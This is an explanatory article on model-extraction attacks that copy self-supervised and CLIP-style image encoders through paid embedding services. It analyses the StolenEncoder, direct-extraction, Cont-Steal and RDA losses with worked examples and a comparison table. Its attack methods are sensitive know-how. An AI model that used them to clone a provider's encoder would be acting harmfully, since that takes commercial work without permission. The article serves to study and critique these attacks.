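# Copying self-supervised image encoders and CLIP-style encoders through their embeddings

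## Image encoders, embedding services and what counts as a copy

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content tend to get embeddings that lie close together. A small classifier that works from embeddings can therefore learn to classify road signs or items of clothing with far fewer labelled examples than a network that starts from raw pixels. Researchers call such uses of embeddings downstream tasks.

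Most encoders of this kind are self-supervised, which means they learn from the images themselves, or from text that accompanies the images on the web, without hand-made labels. Training still takes a great deal of data and hardware, so some companies keep their encoders private and sell the embeddings. A customer has no access to the network but can collect enough embeddings to train a second network that produces similar ones, and three research groups showed how in 2022. The original network is called the target encoder, and the second is called the surrogate encoder, or the copy.

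### How encoders learn

In contrastive learning, the training program makes two randomly altered versions of each picture, called views, and adjusts the encoder so that their embeddings lie close together and far from those of other pictures. The alterations, called augmentations, leave the content recognisable and include crops, flips and colour shifts. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes 2N views from a batch of N pictures by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Each view passes through the encoder and then through a small extra network, the projection head, and the loss applies to the head's output. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the head and keep the encoder, which outputs 2,048 numbers in their standard network, a ResNet-50.

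A close relative of SimCLR is MoCo, for which He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, use a contrastive loss that can be written compactly:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

This loss is called InfoNCE, a name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Here s₊ is the similarity between the query, which is the embedding of one view of a picture, and the embedding of the other view. The K similarities from s₁ onward compare the query with embeddings of other pictures, the negatives, so the denominator sums over K + 1 candidates. Each similarity is a dot product of two vectors of length one, so it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing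 by τ, the temperature, and exponentiating turns the similarities into positive weights. The fraction p is the other view's share of the total weight, and the loss is the negative logarithm of p. Minimizing the loss trains the encoder to pick out the other view from the K + 1 candidates.

In an invented example, two negatives have similarities of 0.2 and 0 to the query, and the temperature τ is 0.1. If the matching view has a similarity of 0.8, its share of the weight is 0.997 and the loss is about 0.003. If its similarity drops to 0.3, its share falls to 0.71 and the loss rises to 0.35. At a temperature of 1, the share in the first case would be only 0.50, so a low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the view that is clearly most similar to the query. He et al. set τ to 0.07.

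SimCLR and MoCo differ mainly in where the negatives come from. SimCLR uses the rest of the batch, which supplies 16,382 negatives for every matching pair at the largest batch size Chen and colleagues tried. MoCo keeps a queue of embeddings from recent batches, computed by a second encoder whose weights are updated slowly to follow those of the first, so that old and new entries stay comparable. Some later methods, such as SimSiam, need no negatives. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) explains that SimSiam avoids the trivial solution of one embedding for every picture by applying the head to only one of the two branches and blocking the training signal through the other.

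All these methods train the encoder to give a picture and its augmented versions nearly the same embedding, a property called invariance. The augmentations determine which changes the encoder learns to ignore. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, so an encoder could match them by colour alone and learn little about their content. Distorting the colours prevents this. As they raised the distortion from one-eighth to full strength, the accuracy of a simple classifier on top of the encoder rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

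Masked-image training has no such requirement. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divide each picture into patches, hide 75% of them at random and pass only the visible patches to the encoder. A smaller network, the decoder, then rebuilds the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The decoder is discarded after training, much like SimCLR's projection head. This method, MAE, compares a reconstruction with the original picture rather than one view with another, so any invariance the encoder acquires is a by-product. MAE also depends far less on augmentation, mainly when the whole network is retrained on labels. Removing all augmentation lowered accuracy in that case only from 84.9% to 84.0%, but the accuracy of a linear classifier on the unchanged embeddings fell from 73.5% to 65.7%. Adding colour changes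 to the crops lowered both scores.

The third family learns from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text and trained CLIP's two encoders together, one for images and one for text. For a batch of N pairs, training computes the cosine similarity of all N × N combinations. It raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the rest, using a loss that measures how well the model matches each picture to its caption and each caption to its picture. CLIP can then label pictures without further training. A user embeds the names of the candidate classes with the text encoder and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's. With this method, called zero-shot classification, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without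 using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples.

CLIP's training encourages invariance less directly than SimCLR's or MoCo's, but more than MAE's. Its only augmentation is a random square crop. A picture keeps its caption when it is seen again with a different crop, which should encourage the encoder to disregard framing, but the loss never compares two views directly, and nothing trains the encoder to ignore colour, which captions often mention. This matters for copying because *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) saves queries by assuming that the target returns similar embeddings for a picture and its augmented versions. That assumption follows fairly directly from how SimCLR and MoCo train an encoder. It is less well supported for CLIP, and MAE's training objective gives no reason to make it.

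### Embedding services and how much an answer reveals

A conventional machine-learning service runs a classifier on its own computers. The customer sends a picture and gets back a label, perhaps with confidence scores. An embedding service returns the picture's embedding instead, and customers use the embeddings to train their own classifiers. Liu and colleagues (2022) named OpenAI, Google and Clarifai as companies able to run such services, and Dziedzic and colleagues mentioned OpenAI and Cohere. The number of inputs a copier sends, counting every repeat and every altered version, is the query budget. The provider typically charges by the query, so a larger query budget costs the copier more.

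An embedding gives the customer much more information per query than a label does. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. An embedding of 512 numbers, stored in the usual 32-bit format, takes up 16,384 bits, and one of 2,048 numbers takes up 65,536. These sizes overstate the useful information, since the numbers in an embedding overlap in what they encode and their last digits carry little of use. But the two outputs still differ in kind, because a label shows which side of a few boundaries a picture falls on, while an embedding gives its position in the whole space, including distinctions that no particular classifier would use. Dziedzic and colleagues hypothesize that encoders might be easier to copy than classifiers because they leak more information.

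*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) compared copies trained on a target's embeddings with copies trained on its predicted labels. The target was a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier on top. When the copier also queried with CIFAR-10 images, the copy trained on embeddings gave the same label as the target on 78.5% of test images, compared with 71.2% for the copy trained on labels. When the queries were photographs of house numbers, agreement fell to 50.7% for the copy trained on embeddings and 19.2% for the copy trained on labels. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%.

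These figures support the hypothesis, but the two attacks use different information. After copying the encoder, Sha and colleagues train a new linear layer on correctly labelled examples from the downstream task. The attack on the classifier uses only the target's outputs, and the outputs of a classifier for animals and vehicles contain little useful information about house numbers. Part of the gap may therefore come from the extra labels.

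### What the copier knows

The three groups of 2022 make much the same assumptions. The copier has black-box access, so they can send pictures and read embeddings but cannot see the weights or the intermediate calculations. They also have some unlabelled pictures of their own, called the surrogate dataset. Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases: the pictures may be part of the target's training data, they may be different pictures of the same kind, or they may come from somewhere else entirely. The last case is the realistic one when the provider trained on private data.

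The copier may also not know the target's architecture, in which case they pick a network that seems powerful enough. They don't need to know which self-supervised method produced the target either. Liu and colleagues note this about their attack, which trains the copy to match embeddings and never runs the target's original training procedure. Dziedzic and colleagues consider copiers with and without knowledge of the target's loss, augmentations and training set.

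Copiers differ more in their motives than in their methods. Liu and colleagues describe a copier who wants accurate downstream classifiers for a small number of queries, either for private use or to sell as a rival service. Sha and colleagues add one who wants a stand-in that behaves like the target for preparing other attacks, such as images altered to fool the target. The first could accept a copy that makes different mistakes from the original, but the second also cares whether the mistakes match.

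### From stolen classifiers to copied encoders

Research on copying models through their public interfaces took shape with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which demonstrated attacks on two commercial providers, BigML and Amazon. One attack recovers a model's weights by solving equations. In a logistic regression, the confidence score is a known function of a weighted sum of the inputs, so inverting that function turns each answer into a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d inputs has d weights and one offset, so d + 1 well-chosen queries with precise answers are enough to determine them all. If the service returns only labels, the copier has to train a substitute from examples, which the paper found less effective though still potentially harmful.

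That early work already contained two different ideas of theft. An attacker could solve the equations to recover the model's exact parameters, or train a substitute that only reproduces its behavior. A copy of a deep network can behave identically without having the same parameters, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A copy with a different architecture can still return nearly identical embeddings, even though it has no matching weights to compare.

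Researchers still study exact recovery. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, review near-exact reconstruction of some multi-layer networks from a few thousand queries, while Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, judge the approach impractical for large networks. The three encoder papers of 2022 treat a copy as successful if it does the same job as the original, and none of them attempts exact recovery.

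Sha et al. released their paper on the Cont-Steal attack in January 2022, and Dziedzic et al. and Liu et al. presented theirs at conferences later that year. Liu et al. call their attack, StolenEncoder, the first of its kind, but the other two groups also present the problem as new, so priority is hard to assign and not very important. More recently, *BESA* (2025) proposes to strengthen encoder-stealing attacks through a technique called perturbation recovery.

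Recent surveys of the wider field give encoders a small place. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by the channel that leaks information, from ordinary queries to power consumption and computing time. They put self-supervised models under query-based attacks, in the branch where the attacker trains a substitute. Wang and Luan separate stealing functionality from stealing architecture, then divide the former by whether the attacker starts with real data or has to synthesise it. They list PtbStolen, an encoder attack, on the real-data side, among methods that exploit signals beyond the usual predictions. However, their formal definition of extraction covers only services that return class probabilities or a top label. It would need adjusting to cover embeddings, which suggests that stealing a classifier is still the standard case.

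### Measuring a copy

If the aim is not to match the weights, researchers usually measure the quality of a copy with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer to predict the classes of a downstream task from its embeddings, and measure accuracy, the share of new test images that the probe labels correctly. For embeddings of 512 numbers and ten classes, that layer has only 5,130 adjustable values (512 × 10 weights and ten offsets), so its accuracy depends mostly on the encoder.

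The accuracy ratio is the copy's downstream accuracy divided by the target's, with the same probe run on both. If the target scores 80% and the copy scores 76%, the ratio is 0.95. The ratio can exceed 1 because a copy can do better than the target on a particular task.

Agreement is the share of test images on which the two classifiers give the same label, right or wrong. If they give the same label on 70 of the 100 images, agreement is 0.70. Zhao and colleagues use the broader term fidelity for how closely a substitute matches its target, and agreement is one way to measure it. The accuracy ratio does not determine agreement. Classifiers that get 80 and 76 images right could agree on as few as 56, if their errors never overlap, or as many as 96, if the copy repeats all of the target's errors and adds four of its own. A copier who wants a useful encoder may accept any agreement in that range,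 but one who wants a stand-in for the target needs agreement near the top of it.

For CLIP-style encoders, zero-shot classification with the original text encoder is a stricter test of a copy than a linear probe. The embeddings of the class names are fixed, so the copy's image embeddings must be positioned correctly relative to them. A copy that reproduced the target's whole embedding space in rotated form could fail this test completely, but it would lose nothing under a linear probe, because the new layer can learn to undo the rotation.

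## What the training objectives ask of the copy

Every method in this section adjusts the copy's weights by gradient descent to reduce a loss computed from both networks' embeddings, while the target's weights stay fixed. The methods differ in which version of a picture each network receives and in how the loss compares the resulting embeddings. Those choices determine which copies have a low loss. In the formulas below, t(x) and c(x) are the target's and the copy's embeddings of a picture x, and x̃ is an augmented version of x.

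### StolenEncoder

The simplest objective is a regression, in which the copy learns to reproduce the target's embeddings number by number. StolenEncoder starts from one:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(t(x),\, c(x)\big)$$

Here D is the surrogate dataset, |D| is the number of pictures in it, and d is a distance between two vectors. Liu and colleagues use Euclidean (ℓ2) distance by default, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the vectors' entries. L₁ falls to zero when the copy matches the target on every picture in D. But D may hold only a few thousand pictures, and a large network can fit that many embeddings without behaving like the target on other pictures.

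Liu and colleagues therefore add augmented pictures. Ideally, the copy would match the target on those too:

$$\mathcal{L}_2' = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(t(\tilde{x}),\, c(\tilde{x})\big)$$

This loss requires the target's embedding of every augmented picture. Training draws a fresh augmentation of each picture in every epoch, or pass through the dataset, so the copier would have to keep querying. StolenEncoder uses a substitute that needs no new queries:

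$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(t(x),\, c(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The copy still receives the augmented picture, but the loss compares its embedding with the target's stored embedding of the unaltered one. The full objective is L₁ + λL₂, and Liu and colleagues set λ to 20. L₂, the term for augmented pictures, therefore accounts for 20/21 of the total weight, or about 95%, even though it contains the approximation. Later work still starts from this formulation. *BESA* applies it to targets whose providers perturb the embeddings before returning them.

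### How far off the stored answer can be

The substitution relies on the target's invariance, which in these symbols means that t(x̃) ≈ t(x). The triangle inequality, by which no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, turns this into a bound. Applied to the triangle with corners t(x), t(x̃) and c(x̃), it gives

$$\Big|\, d\big(t(x), c(\tilde{x})\big) - d\big(t(\tilde{x}), c(\tilde{x})\big) \,\Big| \;\le\; d\big(t(x), t(\tilde{x})\big)$$

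The left side is the error that the substitution introduces for one picture, and the right side is how far the target's embedding moves when the picture changes from x to x̃. If the augmentation barely moves that embedding, the stored embedding is nearly as good as a fresh one for any copy.

In an invented example with embeddings of two numbers, the target places the original picture at (3, 4) and the augmented one at (3.1, 3.9), a shift of 0.141. The copy places the augmented picture at (2.5, 4.2), which is 0.539 from the stored embedding of the original and 0.671 from the correct embedding of the augmented picture. The substitute loss is therefore off by 0.132, just within the limit set by the shift. This bound holds only for a true distance. The squared distances, 0.29 and 0.45, differ by 0.16, which is more than the shift.

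If ε is the target's average shift over the surrogate dataset, averaging the bound over that dataset gives a difference of at most ε between L₂ and L₂′, and so at most λε between the full objectives. This holds for every possible copy, so the best copy under the substitute objective scores within 2λε of the best possible score on the ideal one, because switching from the ideal objective to the substitute and switching back each lose at most λε. With λ at 20 and an average shift of 0.141, the margin is about 5.7. Dividing by the total weight of 21 gives 0.27 in average distance, for target embeddings of length 5. Gradient descent may stop short of the best copy under either objective.

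The bound also applies to the value of the loss, while gradient descent uses its slope. In the example, the substitute pulls the copy's embedding toward (3, 4) instead of (3.1, 3.9), and from the copy's current embedding those directions are only about 5 degrees apart. The angle grows as the copy improves, and once the copy's embedding lies between the two points, the two losses pull it in opposite directions.

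A copy identical to the target scores zero on L₁ + λL₂′ but λε on the objective that StolenEncoder minimizes. To score zero on that objective, a copy must give every augmented version of a picture exactly the embedding that the target gives the original. StolenEncoder's objective therefore favors a copy that is more invariant than its target, though the difference is slight if the target is already close to invariant.

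The size of ε depends on both the encoder and the augmentation. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out that contrastive methods build in particular invariances, which can hurt on tasks that depend on what the encoder has learned to ignore, such as telling red cars from yellow ones. An encoder trained to ignore colour should have a small ε under colour changes. CLIP was trained only with crops, so its ε may not be small under StolenEncoder's default augmentations, which are flips, colour changes and conversion to greyscale.

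The case for the substitution is weaker still for MAE, because it relies on random masking instead of augmentations, as *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) notes. The training objectives suggest that ε could be considerably larger for an MAE target, and that StolenEncoder would then train the copy to ignore changes that the target responds to, but this is an inference and not a measurement. A large ε also allows a large error in the loss but does not guarantee one, because the substitution leaves the loss unchanged if the copy's embedding is equally far from t(x) and t(x̃).

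### Direct extraction

Dziedzic and colleagues describe a more general scheme called direct extraction. The copier makes two views of each picture, sends one to the target and the other to the copy, and applies a loss to the two embeddings. An augmentation may leave the picture unchanged, and both views may be the same, so the scheme covers regression on unaltered pictures, as in L₁, and on a shared augmented view, as in L₂′. Apart from the views, the main choice is which loss to use.

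Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of entries M:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{M}\,\lVert c(x) - t(x) \rVert^2$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Sha and colleagues use the same loss for what they call the conventional attack, the baseline for Cont-Steal. MSE and Euclidean distance have the same minimum, but they weight pictures differently during training. The gradient of MSE is proportional to the error, so a picture whose embedding is off by 1 produces a gradient ten times as large as one that is off by 0.1. With plain Euclidean distance, both pictures count equally because the gradient always has length 1. A few badly matched pictures can therefore dominate training under MSE.

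Neither loss uses negatives. They are not needed to prevent collapse, where an encoder gives every image the same embedding, because the copy is trained to match the embeddings of a frozen target. The best constant output would be the average of the target's embeddings, and its loss would be as large as their spread. Negatives may still improve a copy for other reasons.

InfoNCE, the contrastive loss behind MoCo, needs little change for copying. The query becomes the copy's embedding of a picture, the match is the target's embedding of the same picture, and the negatives can be the target's embeddings of other pictures. Minimizing the loss trains the copy to produce embeddings that are closer to the match than to the negatives.

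Dziedzic and colleagues also try the soft nearest neighbour loss, which they take from a 2019 paper by Frosst, Papernot and Hinton. In its usual form, this loss replaces cosine similarity with squared distance. With one match and the target's other embeddings as negatives, it can be written as

$$-\log \frac{e^{-\lVert c_i - t_i\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\lVert c_i - t_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

where cᵢ and tᵢ are the two networks' embeddings of picture i, T is a temperature, and the sum runs over all the pictures in the batch, including i.

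Although this formula contains distances, its loss can be lower when the copy's embedding differs from the target's than when the two are equal, which is impossible with MSE. Expanding the squares puts the same term, ‖cᵢ‖², in every exponent, and that term cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. If the match is at (3, 4), a single negative is at (4, 3), and T is 1, an exact copy of the match gets 88% of the weight. A copy at (6, 8), which points the same way but is twice as long, gets 98% and so has a lower loss.

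Symmetrised losses, which come from methods such as SimSiam, pass one view's embedding through a small prediction network, compare the output with the other view's embedding, then repeat with the views swapped. Like MSE, they use only matching pairs. The supervised contrastive loss also treats pictures with the same label as matches, so the copier needs labelled queries. Barlow Twins compares the entries of the embeddings across a whole batch. Its loss is lower when each entry agrees with its counterpart in the other view and is uncorrelated with the rest. This is a weakness for copying, because when the target's own entries are correlated, the loss penalises a faithful copy for reproducing those correlations.

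A variant of direct extraction first rebuilds the target's discarded projection head. The copier sends two views of each picture to the target, passes both embeddings through a new head, and trains the head until its outputs for the two views match. The copier then applies the copying loss to the head's outputs instead of the embeddings. Collapse is again possible while training the head, since a head with constant output would match every pair of views perfectly. Dziedzic and colleagues train the head with SimSiam's method, which has a safeguard against this. They note that rebuilding the head in practice requires knowing the target's augmentations and loss, which a copier may not.

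Comparing the networks after a head is also a weaker test of similarity. For example, a linear head that reduces 512 numbers to 128 ignores at least 384 independent directions in the embedding space. Two embeddings could differ along any of these directions without affecting the loss, yet a downstream classifier that uses the embeddings might depend on that difference. The real heads are nonlinear but can also discard information. However, contrastive losses were designed for the output of a head, so comparing the networks there brings the copying objective closer to the one that trained the target.

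### Cont-Steal

Cont-Steal uses a contrastive loss with two sets of negatives. For a batch of N pictures, Sha and colleagues make two views of each, sending one to the target and passing the other to the copy. The loss for picture i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(c_i,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\text{sim}(c_i,\,t_k)/\tau} \;+\; \sum_{k \ne i} e^{\text{sim}(c_i,\,c_k)/\tau}}$$

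where sim is cosine similarity and τ is the temperature. The loss for the batch is the average over its pictures. The sum on the left of the denominator compares the copy's embedding of picture i with all N of the target's embeddings, including the match. The sum on the right compares it with the copy's own embeddings of the other N − 1 pictures. With the batch size of 128 that Sha and colleagues use, each picture has one match and 254 negatives, half of them from each network.

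In an invented example with a batch of two pictures and a temperature of 0.5, the copy's embedding of one picture has a similarity of 0.8 to the target's embedding of the same picture, 0.2 to the target's embedding of the other picture and 0.3 to the copy's own embedding of the other picture. Dividing by the temperature and exponentiating gives weights of 4.95, 1.49 and 1.82. The matching pair's share is 4.95/8.27, or 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. Without the copy's own embedding among the negatives, the share would be 0.77 and the loss 0.26. The extra negatives leave more for training to correct, and training can lower the loss by separating the copy's embeddings of different pictures. Sha and colleagues include them because contrastive learning tends to benefit from more negatives.

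The Cont-Steal paper argues that regression treats each pair of embeddings in isolation, while a contrastive loss uses the embeddings of other images as anchors that help locate each embedding in the space. That is plausible, but the loss only pushes the copy's embedding away from those anchors and does not require it to match the target's distances to them.

For example, suppose the target's embeddings of two pictures are 60 degrees apart, so their similarity is 0.5. An exact copy has a similarity of 1 to each match and 0.5 to each negative, and its loss at a temperature of 0.5 is 0.55. Now suppose each of the copy's embeddings is rotated 30 degrees away from the other picture. The similarity to the match drops to 0.87, but the similarities to the negatives drop further, to 0 for the target's embedding of the other picture and −0.5 for the copy's. The loss falls to 0.22, so Cont-Steal's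 loss favors a copy that exaggerates the separation between the pictures over one that reproduces it.

With 254 negatives spread over many directions, the pushes partly cancel, and at a low temperature a clear match takes nearly all the weight. The distortion should therefore be much smaller than in this example, though it may not disappear entirely. Where the target places many pictures close together, as an encoder might with breeds of dog, the nearby negatives push hardest and from similar directions, so their pushes cancel less.

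Cont-Steal also retains a version of StolenEncoder's assumption. It queries the target with an augmented view instead of reusing a stored embedding of the original image, but it gives the copy a different view and trains the two embeddings to match. If the target's embeddings of the two views differ, the loss trains the copy to ignore that difference. The bound in the previous part still holds if the angle between vectors replaces the distance, since angles obey the triangle inequality. Cosine distance, defined as one minus the cosine similarity, doesn't obey it. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance between neighboring vectors is 0.29, but the distance between the first and last is 1, which is more than the other two combined.

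### Why cosine losses ignore length

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change it. If the target's embedding is (3, 4) and the copy's is (6, 8), their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible value, but the Euclidean distance between them is 5 and the MSE is 12.5. Regression therefore trains the copy to match the target's lengths as well as its directions, whereas a loss built only from cosine similarities, such as Cont-Steal's, doesn't constrain the lengths. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason cosine distance produced worse copies than Euclidean distance in their experiments.

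*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) shows that training with such a loss makes embeddings longer, even though the loss ignores their length. Because changing the length has no effect on the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding, and so is each training step. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step always makes the vector longer. For example, an embedding of length 5 that moves sideways by 1 ends up with a length of √26, or about 5.1. The size of the gradient is sin θ divided by the embedding's length, where θ is the angle between the embedding and the one it is compared with, so doubling the length halves the gradient. Embeddings therefore become harder to turn as they grow.

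This derivation assumes that training can move the embedding directly. In practice, training changes the network's weights, and weight decay, which shrinks them a little at every step, works against the growth. Even so, *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) found that embedding lengths grew during self-supervised training on CIFAR-10 across the models tested. Neither paper is about copying, but the argument depends only on the loss, so it should apply to a copy trained with Cont-Steal, whose loss uses the encoder's output directly.

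Whether embedding lengths matter depends on how the copy is used. Zero-shot classification with CLIP uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on length. A linear probe can compensate for a uniform change of scale by adjusting its weights, but not for a change that varies from picture to picture. Training only on angles does not teach the copy to reproduce any useful information in the lengths of the target's embeddings.

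### Prototypes and the RDA loss

The fourth method, RDA, changes both the stored answer and the loss. In *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) doubt that a target gives an augmented picture nearly the same embedding as the original when the copier's pictures differ from the target's training pictures. To illustrate this, they embedded 500 altered patches of each of five pictures with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted the results. Some patches landed far from the others of the same picture, or among the patches of another picture. The plot shows that such strays exist but not how common they are, because it covers only five pictures and uses t-SNE, which reduces embeddings to two dimensions and can distort the distances between them.

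Their remedy is to store an average. The copier makes n augmented patches of each picture, ten by default, sends them all to the target, and keeps the mean of the n embeddings as the picture's prototype:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} t(\tilde{x}_{i,r})$$

The average squared distance from any point to the n embeddings equals its squared distance to their mean plus the embeddings' spread around that mean. The spread doesn't depend on the copy, so training the copy toward the prototype with MSE is equivalent to training it toward all n embeddings at once. In the earlier example, the target's embeddings (3, 4) and (3.1, 3.9) have a mean of (3.05, 3.95). The copy at (2.5, 4.2) has an average squared distance of 0.37 from the two embeddings, which is its squared distance of 0.365 from the mean plus the spread of 0.005.

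Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of stored answer on one picture by embedding 50 patches of it. The patch embeddings were considerably more similar to their prototype, which is their mean, than to the embedding of the original picture. The prototype was certain to do somewhat better, because the mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them, and cosine similarity behaves much the same way when the vectors have similar lengths. Only the size of the gap is therefore evidence, and it comes from a single picture.

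Training depends on how well the stored answer predicts the target's embedding of a new patch. If σ² is the average squared distance between the embeddings of random patches and their true mean, a prototype made from n patches has an expected squared distance of (1 + 1/n)σ² from the embedding of a new patch, or 1.1σ² for n = 10. For a single stored patch, the expected squared distance is 2σ². For the embedding of the original, which StolenEncoder stores, it is σ² plus that embedding's squared distance from the true mean. So the prototype is the better predictor only if the original's squared distance from the mean exceeds σ²/n, or σ²/10 for ten patches. Heavy cropping makes this likely because the original then looks unlike a typical patch.

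Averaging also shortens the embedding that the copy is trained to match. If ten embeddings of length 1 have a similarity of 0.7 to one another, their mean has a length of about 0.85. A copy that matched this prototype exactly would produce shorter embeddings than the target encoder does, and the difference would be greatest for the pictures whose patches the target encoder embeds furthest apart.

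The RDA loss has two parts. The discriminating loss follows Cont-Steal, with prototypes in place of the target's fresh embeddings. For each picture the copy embeds m patches, five by default. With a single patch, the loss for picture i is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(c_i,\,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i}\left( e^{\text{sim}(c_i,\,p_k)/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(c_i,\,c_k)/\tau} \right)}$$

With several patches, RDA's loss averages the numerator and the denominator over them before taking the logarithm. Unlike Cont-Steal's, its denominator leaves out the match, so the fraction is not a share and can exceed 1. With the similarities and temperature of the earlier two-picture example, the loss is −0.40 for RDA and 0.51 for Cont-Steal. More importantly, RDA's pull toward the match never weakens, because the slope of its loss with respect to the match's similarity is always 1/τ in size. In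 Cont-Steal the size is (1 − p)/τ, where p is the match's share of the weight, so the pull fades as p approaches 1. In the example, the slope's size is 2 for RDA and 0.8 for Cont-Steal.

The aligning loss restores the information about length that cosine similarity discards. It combines two measurements:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} \lVert c_{i,q} - p_i \rVert^2, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} \text{sim}(c_{i,q},\, p_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_A = \log A_i - \log S_i$$

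Here c with the subscripts i and q is the copy's embedding of patch q of picture i, and the method rescales S to lie between 0 and 1 before taking the logarithm. Wu and colleagues call A the amplitude term and S the angle term, although the angle affects both terms and length affects only A. A uses squared distance, which depends on direction as well as length. For example, two vectors of length 5 at right angles have a squared distance of 50, even though their amplitudes are equal.

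The logarithms make a given change in A matter more when A is small. Wu and colleagues argue that an increase from 0.3 to 0.4 should be penalized more than one from 0.8 to 0.9, because it worsens a closer match. With the logarithm, the loss rises by 0.29 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, whereas without it both increases would be 0.1. However, the logarithm also leaves the loss with no lowest value. As the copy's embedding of a single patch approaches the prototype, log A falls without limit and its slope, 2 divided by the distance, grows without limit, while the slope of an ordinary squared error shrinks to zero. This is less of a risk with several patches, since A reaches zero only if the copy gives them all the same embedding. The paper's supplement tests two alternatives, the plain difference A − S and a version with exponentials that reverses the emphasis.

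The full objective is a weighted sum of the two losses, each averaged over the pictures, with weight λ₁ on the discriminating loss and λ₂ on the aligning loss. Both weights are 1 by default, but Wu and colleagues raised λ₂ to 20 for CLIP. They had noticed that CLIP's image embeddings are less evenly spread than those of an encoder trained on ImageNet, and they attribute this to the captions, which share the space. A strong discriminating loss would spread the copy's embeddings more evenly than CLIP's, much as the rotated copy's embeddings in the two-picture example were farther apart than the target's.

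## Controlled comparisons of the training objectives

Researchers can test the arguments about these losses by copying one small encoder several times, changing only the loss, and running the same probe on every copy. The papers that introduced the attacks contain several similar experiments, but many change more than the loss. Sha et al. and Wu et al. each rank their own loss first, so a ranking is more credible when a second group also finds it. None of the tables discussed here report the variation across repeated training runs, so small differences are hard to interpret.

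### Six losses with the same queries

Dziedzic and colleagues compared the most losses. Their main target was a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, which they queried with 9,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set. They then used a linear probe to score each copy on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (the house numbers). They repeated the experiment with a target trained on SVHN and 9,000 queries from the SVHN test set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

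| Loss | CIFAR-10 target, scored on CIFAR-10 | on STL-10 | on SVHN | SVHN target, scored on CIFAR-10 | on STL-10 | on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (target itself) | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 80.5 |
| Soft nearest neighbour | 76.9 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 78.6 |
| MSE | 75.5 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 51.2 | 46.3 | 80.6 |
| InfoNCE | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 56.3 | 50.4 | 86.2 |
| Wasserstein | 63.9 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 46.4 | 40.1 | 69.4 |
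| Supervised contrastive | 78.5 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 92.1 |
| Barlow Twins | 26.9 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 17.9 | 16.3 | 19.4 |

With the CIFAR-10 target, copies trained with the soft nearest neighbour loss came within about two points of the target on CIFAR-10, and those trained with MSE and InfoNCE came within four. With the SVHN target, the soft nearest neighbour loss did worse than MSE on all three tasks, and InfoNCE did better than both. The ranking also depended on the number of queries, so these experiments do not establish which of the three losses is best.

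The CIFAR-10 scores call for some caution because the copier used 9,000 of the 10,000 test pictures as queries. If the probe's accuracy covers the whole test set, the copier already had the target's embeddings for 90% of the scored pictures. If it covers only the 1,000 pictures that the copier did not send, the standard error is about 1.3 points, almost as large as the soft nearest neighbour loss's lead. The STL-10 scores do not have this problem, and the same loss leads there by 2.3 points.

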